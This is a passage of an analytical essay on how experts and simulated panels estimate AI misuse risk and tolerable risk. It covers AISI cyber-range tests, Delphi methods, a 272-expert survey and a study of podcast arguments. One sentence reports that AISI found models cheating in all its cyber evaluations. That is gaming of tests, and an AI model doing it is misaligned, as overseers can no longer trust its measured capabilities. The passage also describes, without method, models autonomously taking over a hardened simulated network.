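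The simulated experts were also sometimes inconsistent, expecting less uplift from a model that could solve a harder task even though the instructions said it could solve the easier ones too. Their ranges were often narrower and more symmetrical than those in the baseline estimates, which removed the rare, very large losses that raise an average. This helps explain why two of the nine models implied that the AI of 2025 made attacks less harmful overall.

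Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, make the best case for simulated panels, though Fritz also worked on SaferAI's December models. They asked panels to predict how well an AI agent had done on a security benchmark, given the scores of other agents. For two leading models, the predictions correlated at 0.91 to 0.98 with the real scores and were off by about 5 percentage points on average. Using the other agents' average score as the prediction gave errors of 12 to 20 points. The panels did much worse when the researchers hid the names of the agents and benchmarks, so they were using relevant knowledge, not just spotting patterns in the numbers. But predicting one more benchmark score is much easier than predicting how many criminals will attack, since criminals don't publish their results.

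Lorenz and Fritz also repeated SaferAI's pilot. Estimates from a simulated panel run on GPT-5.1 differed by an average of 5 points from those of the more worried human group, while the two human groups were 16.6 points apart. A simulated panel can therefore resemble one side of a dispute, but the resemblance doesn't show that this side is right.

Simulated panels may be most useful for finding badly worded questions. When Lorenz and Fritz repeated the ransomware study, the briefing included the figures that 30% of victims pay a ransom and that those who pay give $550,000. The question was about the amount paid when a victim pays, but on each of two panels, four of the five simulated experts started from $165,000, which is 30% of $550,000. The researchers found this by reading the panels' reasons, and after they clarified the question, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6% of the human median.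 SaferAI had confirmed the misreadings in its pilot only after the workshop, and a cheap simulated run beforehand might have exposed the problem.

Simulated experts are less useful for measuring how much people disagree. When one model simulated different specialists, their estimates differed by an average of only 2.4 points in the first round, and by 0.5 points after they had seen a summary of each other's views. When different models simulated the same specialist, the estimates differed by 4.8 points at first and 4.4 afterwards. Five personas on one model are therefore closer to one expert than to five, and their agreement is weak evidence that real experts would agree. Lorenz and Fritz recommend using the differences between models as a better sign of uncertainty.

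### What current models can do

AI has improved quickly since the pilot, when leading models could reliably solve most of the puzzles that had taken the fastest human teams up to half an hour. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in November 2025 the UK AI Security Institute estimated that the length of security tasks models can complete was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 its estimate was every 4.7 months. Task length would grow almost threefold in a year at the first rate and almost sixfold at the second.

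AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes AISI's hardest simulated company network so far. The network had strong security controls, and its designers had not deliberately left a way in. Both OpenAI models in the title took it over without human help in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. A model with a true success rate of 78% would do that only about 5% of the time, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

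One factual question is whether AI can break into a well-protected network by itself, and the result shows that it can, at least under the conditions of the test. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168. The cost also matters for the number of attempts, because attackers can afford to fail often when each try is cheap.

The conditions favoured the models in several ways. AISI had switched off their safeguards, and a setup error gave them a better starting position than intended. The network was small and, unlike most companies' systems, did not use cloud services. It had automated protection but no security team watching for intruders. AISI did not measure how much the models would help human attackers.

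The missing security team could matter most. Suppose a model would always succeed against an undefended copy of the network. Its chance of success falls to 10% if a security team would stop nine attacks out of ten, and to 50% if the team would stop only half. Two people who accept everything in AISI's report could therefore still give fivefold different estimates of the chance that the same attack succeeds against a real company.

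Other tests also suggest a large but incomplete advance. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security firm Irregular found that the model succeeded on 39% of the firm's hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top "Elite" category. In July, AISI had found that models cheated in all of its cyber evaluations, so researchers need to check how a model succeeded as well as whether it did.

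### Attackers, defenders and losses

A test on a simulated network cannot show who would use such a model or why. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) judges in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that AI is unlikely to fundamentally change what hostile groups want, but highly likely to make them faster, more efficient and able to operate on a larger scale. The number of attackers could still rise if AI enables attacks by people who already had the intent but lacked the skill.

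Evidence about actual attacks changed during November. At the start of the month, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months* (Martin, 2026) reported that officials expected many more incidents but that experts had not yet seen attackers exploit more weaknesses. Three weeks later, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that the NCSC had seen AI-assisted attacks rise markedly since September. The attackers were using known weaknesses, and their tools gave them no ability that a typical attacker lacked, but AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent.

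In SaferAI's terms, this is better evidence that AI increases the number of attempts than that it makes an attempt more likely to succeed against a careful company. It does not show how much the total number of attacks has grown, because some criminals may have switched to AI for attacks they would have made anyway. It also does not show the cost to victims.

The effect on defence is a clearer factual crux. Saxe expects AI to help defenders more than attackers. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that the NCSC's Dave Chismon expects AI-assisted attacks to grow because defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. AISI could test part of this disagreement by using the same model to attack copies of the same network, some defended by a human security team and others by a team with AI. If AI helped the defenders stop many more attacks,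 Chismon would still have to ask whether ordinary companies could use it as well as the team in the test. If it barely helped, Saxe would have to explain why defenders should do better outside the test.

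## What can a Delphi panel show about the kind of disagreement?

SaferAI asked its cybersecurity experts only for estimates, so its models cannot show whether people who want different policies disagree about facts or about values. SaferAI used the IDEA protocol, a variant of the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions anonymously in several rounds and see each other's answers between rounds. Researchers can also ask a Delphi panel what its members want and why. Murray Turoff designed a version of the method for this purpose more than 50 years ago, but a very large recent Delphi study of AI risk did not use his questions.

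### Estimating bombs at RAND

Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer introduced the Delphi method in 1953 at the RAND Corporation, a Californian research organisation that worked for the US Air Force. According to Heise's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, they asked seven experts, four of them economists, how many Hiroshima-sized atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States. In *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (1963), Dalkey and Helmer say they aimed to obtain the most reliable consensus from a group of experts.

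Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, lists three features of a Delphi panel. Panellists answer anonymously. They answer more than once, and between rounds the organisers send them a summary of the group's answers. The group's opinion is a statistic, such as the median of the final answers. Dalkey wanted to avoid the faults of meetings, where whoever talks most has the most influence and people feel pressure to conform. But some of that pressure remains in the version Helmer described in *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967). The organisers invite anyone whose answer is outside the middle half of the group's to defend or reconsider it, and moving towards the middle is the easiest way to avoid writing a defence.

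RAND tested the Delphi method on students in 1968, using about 350 general-knowledge questions whose answers the researchers knew. More often than not, anonymous feedback made a group's answers more accurate, while face-to-face discussion made them less accurate. Answers also usually converged (Dalkey, 1968, *Experiments in Group Prediction*). But how much students changed an answer depended on its distance from the group's median as well as from the truth, so they were partly just moving towards each other. *Delphi Assessment* (Sackman, 1974), a review also published by RAND, concluded that conventional Delphi was unreliable and scientifically unvalidated.

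Dalkey's experiments at RAND covered only factual questions. He considered it an open question whether value judgments are fundamentally different, but noted that they tend to be much vaguer. They also have no known correct answers to check against, so if a panel converged on how many deaths are worth risking for faster medical research, an experiment like his could not show whether its answer had improved.

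### Turoff's Policy Delphi

Turoff introduced the Policy Delphi in 1969 and published an account of it in 1970. In a chapter of *The Delphi Method* (Linstone and Turoff, 1975), he argues that a policy issue has "no experts, only informed advocates and referees". The organisers of a Policy Delphi therefore look for the strongest opposing views and leave the decision to someone else. They may choose panellists who are unlikely to agree.

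The panel first settles how to state the issue and what the options are. Panellists then take initial positions, explain their disagreements, evaluate each other's reasons and reconsider the options. Turoff wanted the organisers to find out whether people disagreed about an option because they were uncertain about its consequences or because they had different interests. He expected this to be difficult, since people are not always aware of their own motives.

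Panellists rate each option for desirability and feasibility, and each supporting argument for importance and for their confidence that it is valid. The scales have no neutral point, because Turoff thought neutral answers added little to a debate, but panellists can always answer "no judgment".

Suppose a panel considers a ban on publishing the weights of any AI model that matches leading virologists at laboratory troubleshooting. Three invented panellists might answer like this:

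| Item | Scale | Carla | Dev | Erin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ban | Desirability | Very desirable | Undesirable | Undesirable |
| The ban | Feasibility | Possibly feasible | Possibly feasible | Possibly feasible |
| "Without a ban, many more people could make a dangerous virus" | Confidence | Reliable | Unreliable | Reliable |
| "Without a ban, many more people could make a dangerous virus" | Importance | Very important | Very important | Slightly important |
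| "A ban would leave a few companies in control of the best AI" | Confidence | Reliable | Reliable | Reliable |
| "A ban would leave a few companies in control of the best AI" | Importance | Slightly important | Slightly important | Very important |

A simple poll would count Dev and Erin together because both oppose the ban. But Dev agrees with Carla about which argument matters more and only doubts that the argument about viruses is true. A good laboratory trial with novices might change his mind, but it would do little to change Erin's, because she already accepts the argument about viruses and cares more about the concentration of power.

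The scales do not separate facts from values perfectly. Turoff also labels desirability "Effectiveness or Benefits" and defines a very desirable option as one that will have a positive effect and little or no negative effect, so a desirability rating is partly a forecast. Feasibility includes whether the public would accept the option, which is a fact about other people's values. Importance is ambiguous too. Turoff points out that someone may rate an argument they think false as important because others believe it. Erin might have rated the argument about viruses low because she expects vaccines to contain any epidemic, which would make her disagreement with Carla factual. The organisers would need to read her reasons to find out.

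A 1970 Policy Delphi on civil defence took a more direct approach by asking panellists to circle "could" or "could not", and "should" or "should not", for some statements. The panel wrote about eight times as much material as it had received at the start, so the method can be a lot of work for the organisers.

People with strong views may need several rounds to take their opponents seriously. Turoff observed that in the second round they often assume the other side has misunderstood the problem and that a few comments will correct the misunderstanding. They discover only in the third round that the other side also thinks it has good arguments. He therefore recommended four or more rounds for such panels. He also warned that if the organisers fail to explore a strong minority view, its supporters often drop out, which leaves an artificial consensus.

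### What 272 experts said about AI

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, June 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study that ran from September to November 2025. In it, 272 experts from 37 countries assessed 24 risks, and 214 completed all three rounds. For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. They did this once for business as usual, in which nobody adds new safeguards against AI risks, and once for "pragmatic mitigations", in which organisations and governments make cost-effective efforts to reduce them.

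One of the risks, "weapons and cyberattacks", is close to what other researchers call misuse. It covers people using AI to write malware, develop chemical, biological or autonomous weapons, or cause mass harm with weapons. The experts' mean estimate of the chance that it would cause catastrophic harm by 2030 was 21.0% under business as usual (95% interval 15.1% to 27.5%) and 12% with pragmatic mitigations.

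That interval shows how precisely the study measured the experts' average opinion, not the range of their opinions, which was much wider. Eighty-four experts said they had expertise in this risk. If all of them answered, an interval of this width implies that their answers had a standard deviation of about 29 percentage points. For instance, if 64 experts had said 5% and the other 20 had said 72%, the mean would be 21% and the interval almost the same, but the median would be only 5%. The real answers were surely less tidy, but with so much spread, a mean of 21% may be well above what a typical expert thought.

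The fall from 21% to 12% is also hard to interpret. Saeri and colleagues described pragmatic mitigations only briefly, to avoid anchoring the experts, and acknowledge that people may have imagined different policies. An expert who expected a large improvement might have had more faith in safeguards than one who expected little, or might have been imagining stricter ones. Saeri and colleagues did not ask what any safeguard would cost, so their results cannot show how much risk the experts would tolerate to avoid that cost.

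### A million deaths or $100 billion

The severity scale covers ten kinds of harm. Its catastrophic category includes more than a million deaths, a financial loss of $100 billion, a power failure across several countries, the global collapse of democracy and a total surveillance state. Grouping these treats them as roughly equally bad, so the 21% figure includes a value judgment.

We can work out the scale's exchange rate between deaths and money. The catastrophic level starts at a million deaths or $100 billion, which implies $100,000 per death. Two levels lower, the upper limits for "substantial" harm are 99 deaths and $100 million, or about $1 million per death. The scale therefore puts a price on lives, and that price is inconsistent across levels. Saeri and colleagues accept that the harms at each level may not be equivalent, and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer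 to 100 million deaths than to one million.

Experts also had to decide for themselves which harms to consider when using the scale, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that some may have concentrated on one kind, such as financial loss, because it was easy to count. Suppose two experts both estimate a 2% chance of an attack that kills a million people and a 20% chance of one that costs $100 billion. If one thinks mainly about deaths and the other mainly about money, the first might answer 2% and the second 20%. They would seem to disagree tenfold about the risk, although they agree on both forecasts.

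Experts could also differ on whether the losses from many ordinary crimes can add up to a catastrophe. One wrote that AI-assisted cyberattacks already cost far more than the "$20b per year" needed for a catastrophe, presumably dividing $100 billion by five years. Losses reported to the FBI would pass $100 billion within five years at the 2025 rate of nearly $21 billion a year, though many of those crimes involve no AI. Another expert might count only a single enormous attack. The two could then answer 95% and 5% while expecting the same future.

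The scale may also leave out things that experts care about. When all 272 experts named up to three risks that concerned them most, overreliance on AI ranked eighth, compared with twentieth by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that the experts may have weighed concerns the scale did not fully capture, or that some risks outside their field may have come to mind more easily.

### Why other panels gave lower figures

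Forecasting tournaments have produced far lower estimates than the 21% in Saeri and colleagues' study. Saeri and colleagues cite tournament figures of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030 for catastrophes that kill at least 800 million people. But the tournaments required 800 times as many deaths as the study did, and financial loss alone could not qualify. Someone could therefore give 21% under the study's definition and 0.1% under the tournaments' definition without contradicting themselves.

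The death threshold can't be the only reason the Delphi panel's estimate for weapons and cyberattacks alone is as high as 21%. The medians from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 expert panel imply about a 16% chance that by 2031 AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. That estimate is lower even though it covers accidents as well as attacks and has a far lower threshold for deaths and the same threshold for damage. The Delphi estimate may be higher partly because experts counted intangible harms or added up losses across many attacks, or because it is a mean rather than a median.

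The choice of experts may matter too. Participants needed relevant experience or publications to join the study, but they decided for themselves which of the 24 risks they knew enough about to rate. A malware specialist could therefore help set the figure for a category that includes biological weapons. Saeri and colleagues also acknowledge that experts may be especially worried about their own subjects. If all 272 participants had estimated this risk, the researchers could have checked whether the 84 self-described specialists were more worried than the rest.

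In *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts* (Burnham), the study's co-author Peter Slattery says that the team is not predicting that these harms will definitely happen, only reporting what experts think deserves attention. The study itself goes further and concludes that many risk-governance frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. It cites two documents for this, one of them an American guideline on dam safety. A limit meant to protect people from floods may be too strict for the study's category of catastrophe, which can include a purely financial loss.

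### Where the experts failed to agree

The experts also used five-point scales to rate how vulnerable different groups are to each risk and how responsible each group is for addressing it. According to the study's main text, a rating reached consensus if at least 90% of the experts were within one point of the median and more than 60% chose the median. In a supplement, the 60% threshold is given as 50%. Saeri and colleagues applied no such rule to the severity estimates, where experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe.

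The experts most often failed to reach consensus when the median rating was in the middle of the scales. They reached consensus 81% of the time when the median vulnerability rating was 5 ("extremely vulnerable"), but only 14% of the time when it was 3 ("moderately vulnerable").

The rule itself may explain part of this difference. If the median is 5, the highest possible rating, more than half of the experts chose 5, so the group automatically meets the 50% condition. With a median of 3, 30% could choose 2, 40% could choose 3 and 30% could choose 4. The group would then fail to reach consensus even though everyone was within one point of the median.

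Saeri and colleagues argue that disagreement about vulnerability is largely empirical, because better evidence could in principle show who is exposed to a risk. They consider disagreement about responsibility largely normative, that is, about what ought to be the case. Their example is whether companies that supply computing power or data should be responsible for harm that arises when many AI systems interact. They say the answer depends on how much weight someone gives to distant causes and on where legal liability should fall, and that more data would not settle it.

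That claim is plausible for the example, but the study's definition of responsibility makes it doubtful in general. The study defines responsibility in terms of obligation (who should take the lead), capability (who has the skills and resources to address the risk) and causal influence (whose actions contribute to the harm). Capability and causal influence are mainly factual.

Each expert gave a single rating that combined obligation, capability and causal influence, so the ratings don't show which of these the experts disagreed about. Suppose two experts rate cloud companies' responsibility for AI-assisted cyberattacks by averaging the three parts, and both give obligation a 4. One thinks the companies can identify attackers among their customers, and gives capability a 5 and causal influence a 3. The other thinks they can't, and gives capability and causal influence a 1 each. Their overall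 ratings are 4 and 2, and they differ only because the experts disagree about facts. Saeri and colleagues list the single rating among the study's limitations, but they do not apply this limitation to their claim that the disagreement is normative.

The experts' written comments show several kinds of disagreement about responsibility. One expert raised a factual objection about misinformation, saying the rest of the panel misunderstood what developers of general-purpose AI can technically prevent. Another objected to holding regulators responsible for AI-assisted fraud, comparing this to saying judges are responsible for crimes. That dispute is largely about what "responsible" means, and the two sides might still agree about what regulators should do.

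Disagreement about vulnerability isn't purely empirical either. The study defined vulnerability as a combination of exposure to a risk and sensitivity to the resulting harm. When rating attacks on AI systems, one expert argued that users would suffer harm but were not exposed in the relevant sense, because the attacks target developers and the companies that deploy AI. More data about attacks would not show whether to call those users vulnerable.

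### Questions that would separate facts from values

A panel could learn more by studying one policy in detail. For the ban on publishing model weights, it could ask each expert to estimate the yearly chance of an attack that kills more than a million people and, separately, the chance of a single attack that costs more than $100 billion. It could then ask how much the ban would lower each probability and what the ban would cost. The organisers could also replace the single rating for responsibility with separate questions about who could prevent an attack, whose actions make one more likely and who ought to act.

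To find out whether panellists' values differ, the organisers could ask everyone to assume the same facts. Suppose that 60 of 100 panellists support the ban on the basis of their own estimates. The organisers then ask them all to assume that the ban would lower the yearly chance of a million deaths by exactly 0.1 percentage points, cost $5 billion a year and have no other important effects. If 95 now support it, differences in their estimates probably caused most of the original disagreement. If nobody changes position, the two groups' values probably differ, unless some panellists are still relying on their own estimates.

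The organisers could repeat the question with reductions of 0.01 and 1 percentage point. Someone who rejects the ban at 0.01 but accepts it at 0.1 has a tolerance threshold between the two. Comparing these ranges would show how much the panellists' thresholds differ, even if they all agree about this ban.

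## How much of the disagreement is about values?

A Delphi panel could separate factual from value disagreements by asking its members to assume the same numbers. Most people who argue about AI in public will never answer such a questionnaire, so Koçak and colleagues tried to separate the two using what these people had already said. In a study first posted in December 2025 and revised in September 2026, they conclude that disputes about existential risk and jobs are mostly about causes and forecasts, and much less about values.

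### Extracting arguments from a podcast

The study used all but two of the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, released between April 2018 and March 2026. The podcast consists of long interviews, and its guests include many AI researchers and technology executives. Language models summarised what each guest had said about the risks and effects of AI, then broke each summary into conclusions and the premises behind them. The models labelled every premise as a current fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or an evaluation. They also supplied premises that an argument needed but the guest had left unstated. DeepSeek and Claude did each task separately, then GPT-4.1 compared their answers with the source and wrote the final version. This produced 1,943 conclusions from 364 guest appearances.

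To find disagreements, the models paired each optimistic conclusion on a topic with each pessimistic one from a different guest, even if the two guests had never met. They then checked whether one person could consistently hold both conclusions. If not, they identified the premises that clashed and picked out the root disagreements, which would remain even if the guests settled the others.

Two doctoral students checked the extraction. They worked out the arguments in 30 summaries by hand and then reviewed the models' versions. In November 2025, at least one student was only partly satisfied with 11 of 109 chains of reasoning. With output from June 2026, both fully accepted 196 of 200 chains and found nothing the models had made up.

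That is good evidence that the models can find the argument in a summary. But the students started from the models' own summaries, not the interviews, and they did not check whether two arguments clashed or whether a clash was about facts or values. The main result depends on those later judgements. Koçak and colleagues tested them by reporting how often the models agreed with one another, which is a weaker test.

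### What opposing guests disagreed about

In the debate about existential risk, 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions formed 9,182 pairs, and the models classified 7,526 of them as real conflicts. The table shows the average make-up of the root disagreements in this debate and in two others, about jobs and AI companions.

| Root disagreement | Existential risk | Jobs | Companionship |
|---|---|---|---|
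| Causal | 40.1% | 37.8% | 42.3% |
| Forecast | 25.7% | 47.8% | 10.7% |
| Current fact | 19.0% | 7.5% | 6.9% |
| Evaluative | 11.1% | 6.7% | 29.6% |
| Definitional | 4.0% | 0.2% | 10.4% |

Guests on both sides of the existential-risk debate expressed values, but evaluations made up a smaller share of the root disagreements (11.1%) than of the premises in their arguments (16.6%). Forecasts made up a larger share of the roots (25.7%) than of the premises (10.7%). The 7,526 pairs reuse just 193 conclusions, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent pairs would. Koçak and colleagues allowed for this by resampling the conclusions, and evaluative roots were still rarer than expected from the number of evaluative premises.

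The debate about companionship looks different. Eugenia Kuyda, whose company makes the AI companion Replika, said that 80% of conversations with it make users feel better. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman's argument doesn't contradict that figure. He values real human contact more, and better measurements of loneliness would not change that. This debate had more value disagreements than the premises would predict, but it had only 265 conflicting pairs and the difference was not statistically significant.

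Two of the comparisons about jobs involve policy. Sam Altman of OpenAI and the investor Ray Dalio both expect automation to eliminate jobs. They disagree about two causal questions, whether the gains will be widely shared and whether the labour market will adjust by itself. They also disagree about two questions of value, including whether a change that benefits people on average but harms many of them calls for urgent action. The economist Paul Krugman opposed a universal basic income because robots were not taking all the jobs, and said he might reconsider if they were. His disagreement with the AI investor Kai-Fu Lee stemmed only from differences over facts. Policy disputes can therefore involve values or only facts, and two examples are too few to show which is more common.

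### Misuse in the podcast study

Koçak and colleagues did not analyse misuse as a separate debate, and they had little material to do so with. Among their 107 topics, cybersecurity had 23 conclusions, biological weapons had 16, and chemical and nuclear weapons had two. The four optimistic and 11 pessimistic conclusions about biological weapons could have formed at most 44 opposing pairs.

The study confusingly places arguments about misuse on both sides of the debate on existential risk. Eight guests argued that the danger comes from people misusing AI rather than from AI acting on its own, which the study counts as a reason for optimism. Three others, on the pessimistic side, argued that AI would help malevolent people cause a catastrophe. Someone very worried about bioterrorism could therefore have ended up in either camp. The 11.1% figure is not a reliable estimate of the share of the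 misuse dispute that is about values.

The same interviews could support a better test. They contain 157 conclusions about regulation, of which 38 are optimistic and 65 pessimistic. Pairing the optimistic conclusions with the pessimistic ones would give up to 2,470 pairs, slightly more than the debate about jobs provided. The researchers would have to re-sort the conclusions by what each guest wanted governments to do, because the current labels describe attitudes to AI, not to regulation.

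### Values that a question about risk cannot reveal

One objection is that people often leave their values unstated. In the podcast study, 42.5% of evaluative premises were unstated, compared with about 9% of premises about current facts. Koçak and colleagues reply that their models recovered the unstated ones. This only partly answers the objection, because a model can usually fill a gap in an argument with a value that everyone shares. To complete an argument by the historian Yuval Noah Harari, for example, the models added that destroying the foundations of human society would be catastrophically undesirable, which no opponent would deny. How much risk to accept for the sake of useful technology is more controversial, but the argument can be completed without specifying how much Harari would accept.

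Koçak and colleagues' comparison of the AI researcher Yann LeCun with the AI safety specialist Roman Yampolskiy may have missed a difference in values. They say the two men's values don't clash, since both treat extinction as unacceptable. But neither of the extracted arguments contains an evaluative premise, and the two conclusions apply different standards. Yampolskiy concludes that nobody can guarantee permanent safety, and LeCun that the risks are manageable. Someone could believe that no guarantee is possible and still think the remaining danger worth accepting. Beliefs surely explain much of the disagreement, since Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) gives Yampolskiy's estimate of the chance of doom as 99.99%, while LeCun thinks doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. But the men may also differ in how much safety they demand, which the method could not have detected.

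Koçak and colleagues also cite the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 adversarial collaboration. They argue that unstated values could easily have emerged during months of direct discussion, yet the disagreement still proved to be about causes and forecasts. But that project asked for the probability of an existential catastrophe, and the right answer doesn't depend on how much risk a person would tolerate. If two participants had both said 5%, they would have counted as agreeing even if one wanted to ban advanced AI and the other wanted to subsidise it.

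The same limit applies to the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey. The institute reports that forecasters' written reasons differed over whether smaller disasters would lead to protective rules before a disaster killed 10% of humanity. That disagreement is factual, as expected when the question is factual.

A probability question can also make a practical disagreement look larger than it is. Rosenberg and colleagues quote a sceptic in the 2023 project who thought that a 1% chance and a 25% chance of 60% of humanity dying should lead to the same policy, because both were "too damn high". This person would evidently not tolerate even a 1% risk. Moving from the sceptics' estimate to the concerned group's would multiply the risk many times without changing this person's view of the right policy. Some people on opposite sides of the wide gap the project recorded might therefore have voted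 for the same law.

### Do people's preferences follow their beliefs?

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts what they believed and what they wanted. They said when people should build artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. They also rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 to 5. Those who wanted AGI soon averaged 3.4 on the statement that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, while those who never wanted it averaged 1.8. Field describes two clusters of belief, one that AI is a controllable tool and the other that it is an uncontrollable agent.

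Field's survey supports Koçak and colleagues, because what the experts wanted correlated with what they expected. But the correlation does not show which came first, and someone who dislikes the idea of building AGI may find reassuring claims about off-switches harder to believe. Only about 10% of those invited took part. Field did not ask how much risk the experts would accept, so the survey could not compare the influence of risk tolerance with that of belief. The survey's statements also concerned AI's own behaviour much more than its misuse.

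Two other results from Field's survey suggest that the sceptic quoted above is not unusual. 43% of respondents agreed that catastrophic risks from AI are generally overstated, and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. If the same people answered both questions, at least 20% thought the risks are generally overstated but should still concern researchers.

Disagreements about the size of AI risk therefore seem to be mostly factual. There is much less evidence about disagreements over what to do. One way to look for value cruxes is to ask whether people would keep their current positions if everyone accepted the same estimate of Δp, the added risk.

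### How much added risk is tolerable?

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, proposed stating explicitly how much risk is too much. A threshold might be that the likelihood of cybercriminals using an AI system to do a given amount of damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points. This maximum increase is t, the tolerance threshold. Their example leaves both quantities as variables, X and Y.

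Developers mostly avoid putting a number on the risk they accept. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), they usually rely on capability thresholds, which specify the capabilities that require a company to add protections. A company can set these thresholds without revealing how much risk it accepts. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one company a score of 7% for setting a risk tolerance, because its framework only implies one through phrases such as "could cause severe public safety risks".

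*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the wording on cyberattacks in three leading companies' safety policies. Google DeepMind's threshold refers to additional expected harm "at severe scale" but gives no figure. OpenAI's "High" level describes what a model can do, such as automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Anthropic's policy of February 2026 had no cyber threshold. A reader of the three documents could not tell whether the companies tolerate very different amounts of risk or the same amount.

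Laws in California and New York define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Two people can accept that definition and still disagree about whether a 1% or 0.01% yearly chance of such harm is too high.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) calculates tolerances for a different danger, an AI takeover. It asks what immediate risk of extinction a benevolent planner should accept in return for an economy that grows by 30% a year instead of 1.75%. In the cases below, the planner discounts future welfare by 3% a year. The factual assumptions stay the same, and the only change is in θ, which measures risk aversion, or how quickly extra wealth stops mattering to people. The last column repeats the calculation with a different starting level of wealth.

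| Risk aversion (θ) | Tolerable extinction risk, as published | With consumption at 50 times subsistence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 68% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 8.8% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 1.1% |

The formula for the value of consuming an amount C explains the steep fall:

u(C) = (C^(1−θ) − 1) / (1 − θ).

When θ is above 1, this value cannot exceed 1/(θ − 1), however rich people become. A society already close to that ceiling would gain little from faster growth, so it has little reason to risk extinction for it. When θ is 1 or less, there is no ceiling, so enough growth can justify a very large risk of extinction.

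The published figures exaggerate the effect. They imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the subsistence minimum, which puts them within about 0.002% of the ceiling when θ is 2. If people instead consume 50 times the minimum, which seems more realistic, the tolerable risks in the first and last rows differ by a factor of about 60 rather than 40,000. That is still a large disagreement between people who accept the same facts. Economists can estimate θ from how people behave, but whether a government should take risks with everyone's lives the way individuals take risks with their own money is a question of value.

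The heads of AI companies may be the clearest examples of people with a high tolerance for risk. Dario Amodei put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25% in 2025, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), yet he leads a company that builds AI. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, one of the best-known people warning about AI, puts the risk of extinction at 10% to 20%. Growiec and Prettner suspect that company heads have an unusually low aversion to existential risk, but add that competition may make them feel forced to take the risk.

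These numbers are estimates of the total risk, so they cannot by themselves show that Amodei tolerates more risk than Hinton does. Someone who expects rivals to build the same systems anyway may think that one careful company adds almost nothing to the total, or even reduces it. Amodei and Hinton would have to agree on how much risk Anthropic itself adds before anyone could compare how much risk each would accept. Hinton has also told CNN, according to Axios, that such probabilities are only gut feelings.

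### Who has to prove what?

When evidence is thin, a rule about the burden of proof can decide the outcome. In the debate described earlier, Righetti put that burden on policymakers, while Miotti and Wasil put it on developers. The investor Marc Andreessen takes a stronger position than Righetti. Two of his premises in the podcast study are that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof and that AI destroying humanity is an extraordinary claim.

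The models labelled the first of these premises as evaluative. When they compared Andreessen's argument with one by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects a misaligned AI to escape human control, they found four clashes and labelled none of them evaluative. They did not count the difference over how much proof to demand, perhaps because Yudkowsky never said what standard he would apply. When classifying by hand, Koçak and colleagues labelled a few similar disputes evaluative, including one over whether estimates of risk justify action at all. They acknowledge that their five categories do not separate disagreements about the world from disagreements about what counts as a good reason to believe or act.

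If everyone agreed on Δp, most of this dispute would disappear. Righetti, Miotti and Wasil could each compare it with the risk they were willing to accept, and nobody would need a rule for doubtful cases. But they might agree only that the best estimate is 0.1% and that the true value could be anywhere between 0.001% and 2%. One person might then act on the best estimate and another on the upper limit, and they couldn't settle which to use from the facts they had.

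### Downloadable weights

People can agree on the facts about publishing a model's weights and still disagree about whether to publish them. Suppose everyone agrees that publishing would add 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a cyberattack that does $500 billion of damage, which is an expected loss of $500 million a year. Suppose they also agree that it would bring $300 million a year in cheaper software and faster research, compared with offering the same model through a monitored service. On those figures, keeping the weights private is better by $200 million a year. Someone who thinks that spreading control of AI among many people is worth more than that would still publish the weights.

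Elizabeth Seger's argument that open models prevent a mass concentration of power has this form. Agreeing on Δp would not refute it unless the agreed figure was very high. But her opponents may also worry about concentrated power. Of the 138 podcast conclusions about corporate and state power, 101 were pessimistic and 25 optimistic, which suggests that this worry is widespread. People may disagree less about whether dispersed power is good than about the factual question of whether publishing one more model would disperse it.

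Some people would also count dispersed power as a form of safety. Seven podcast guests described concentrated control of AI as a route to oppression that might become permanent. If open models make such oppression less likely, an estimate of overall risk should include that benefit. An agreement on Δp that covered only cyberattacks and epidemics would leave it out.

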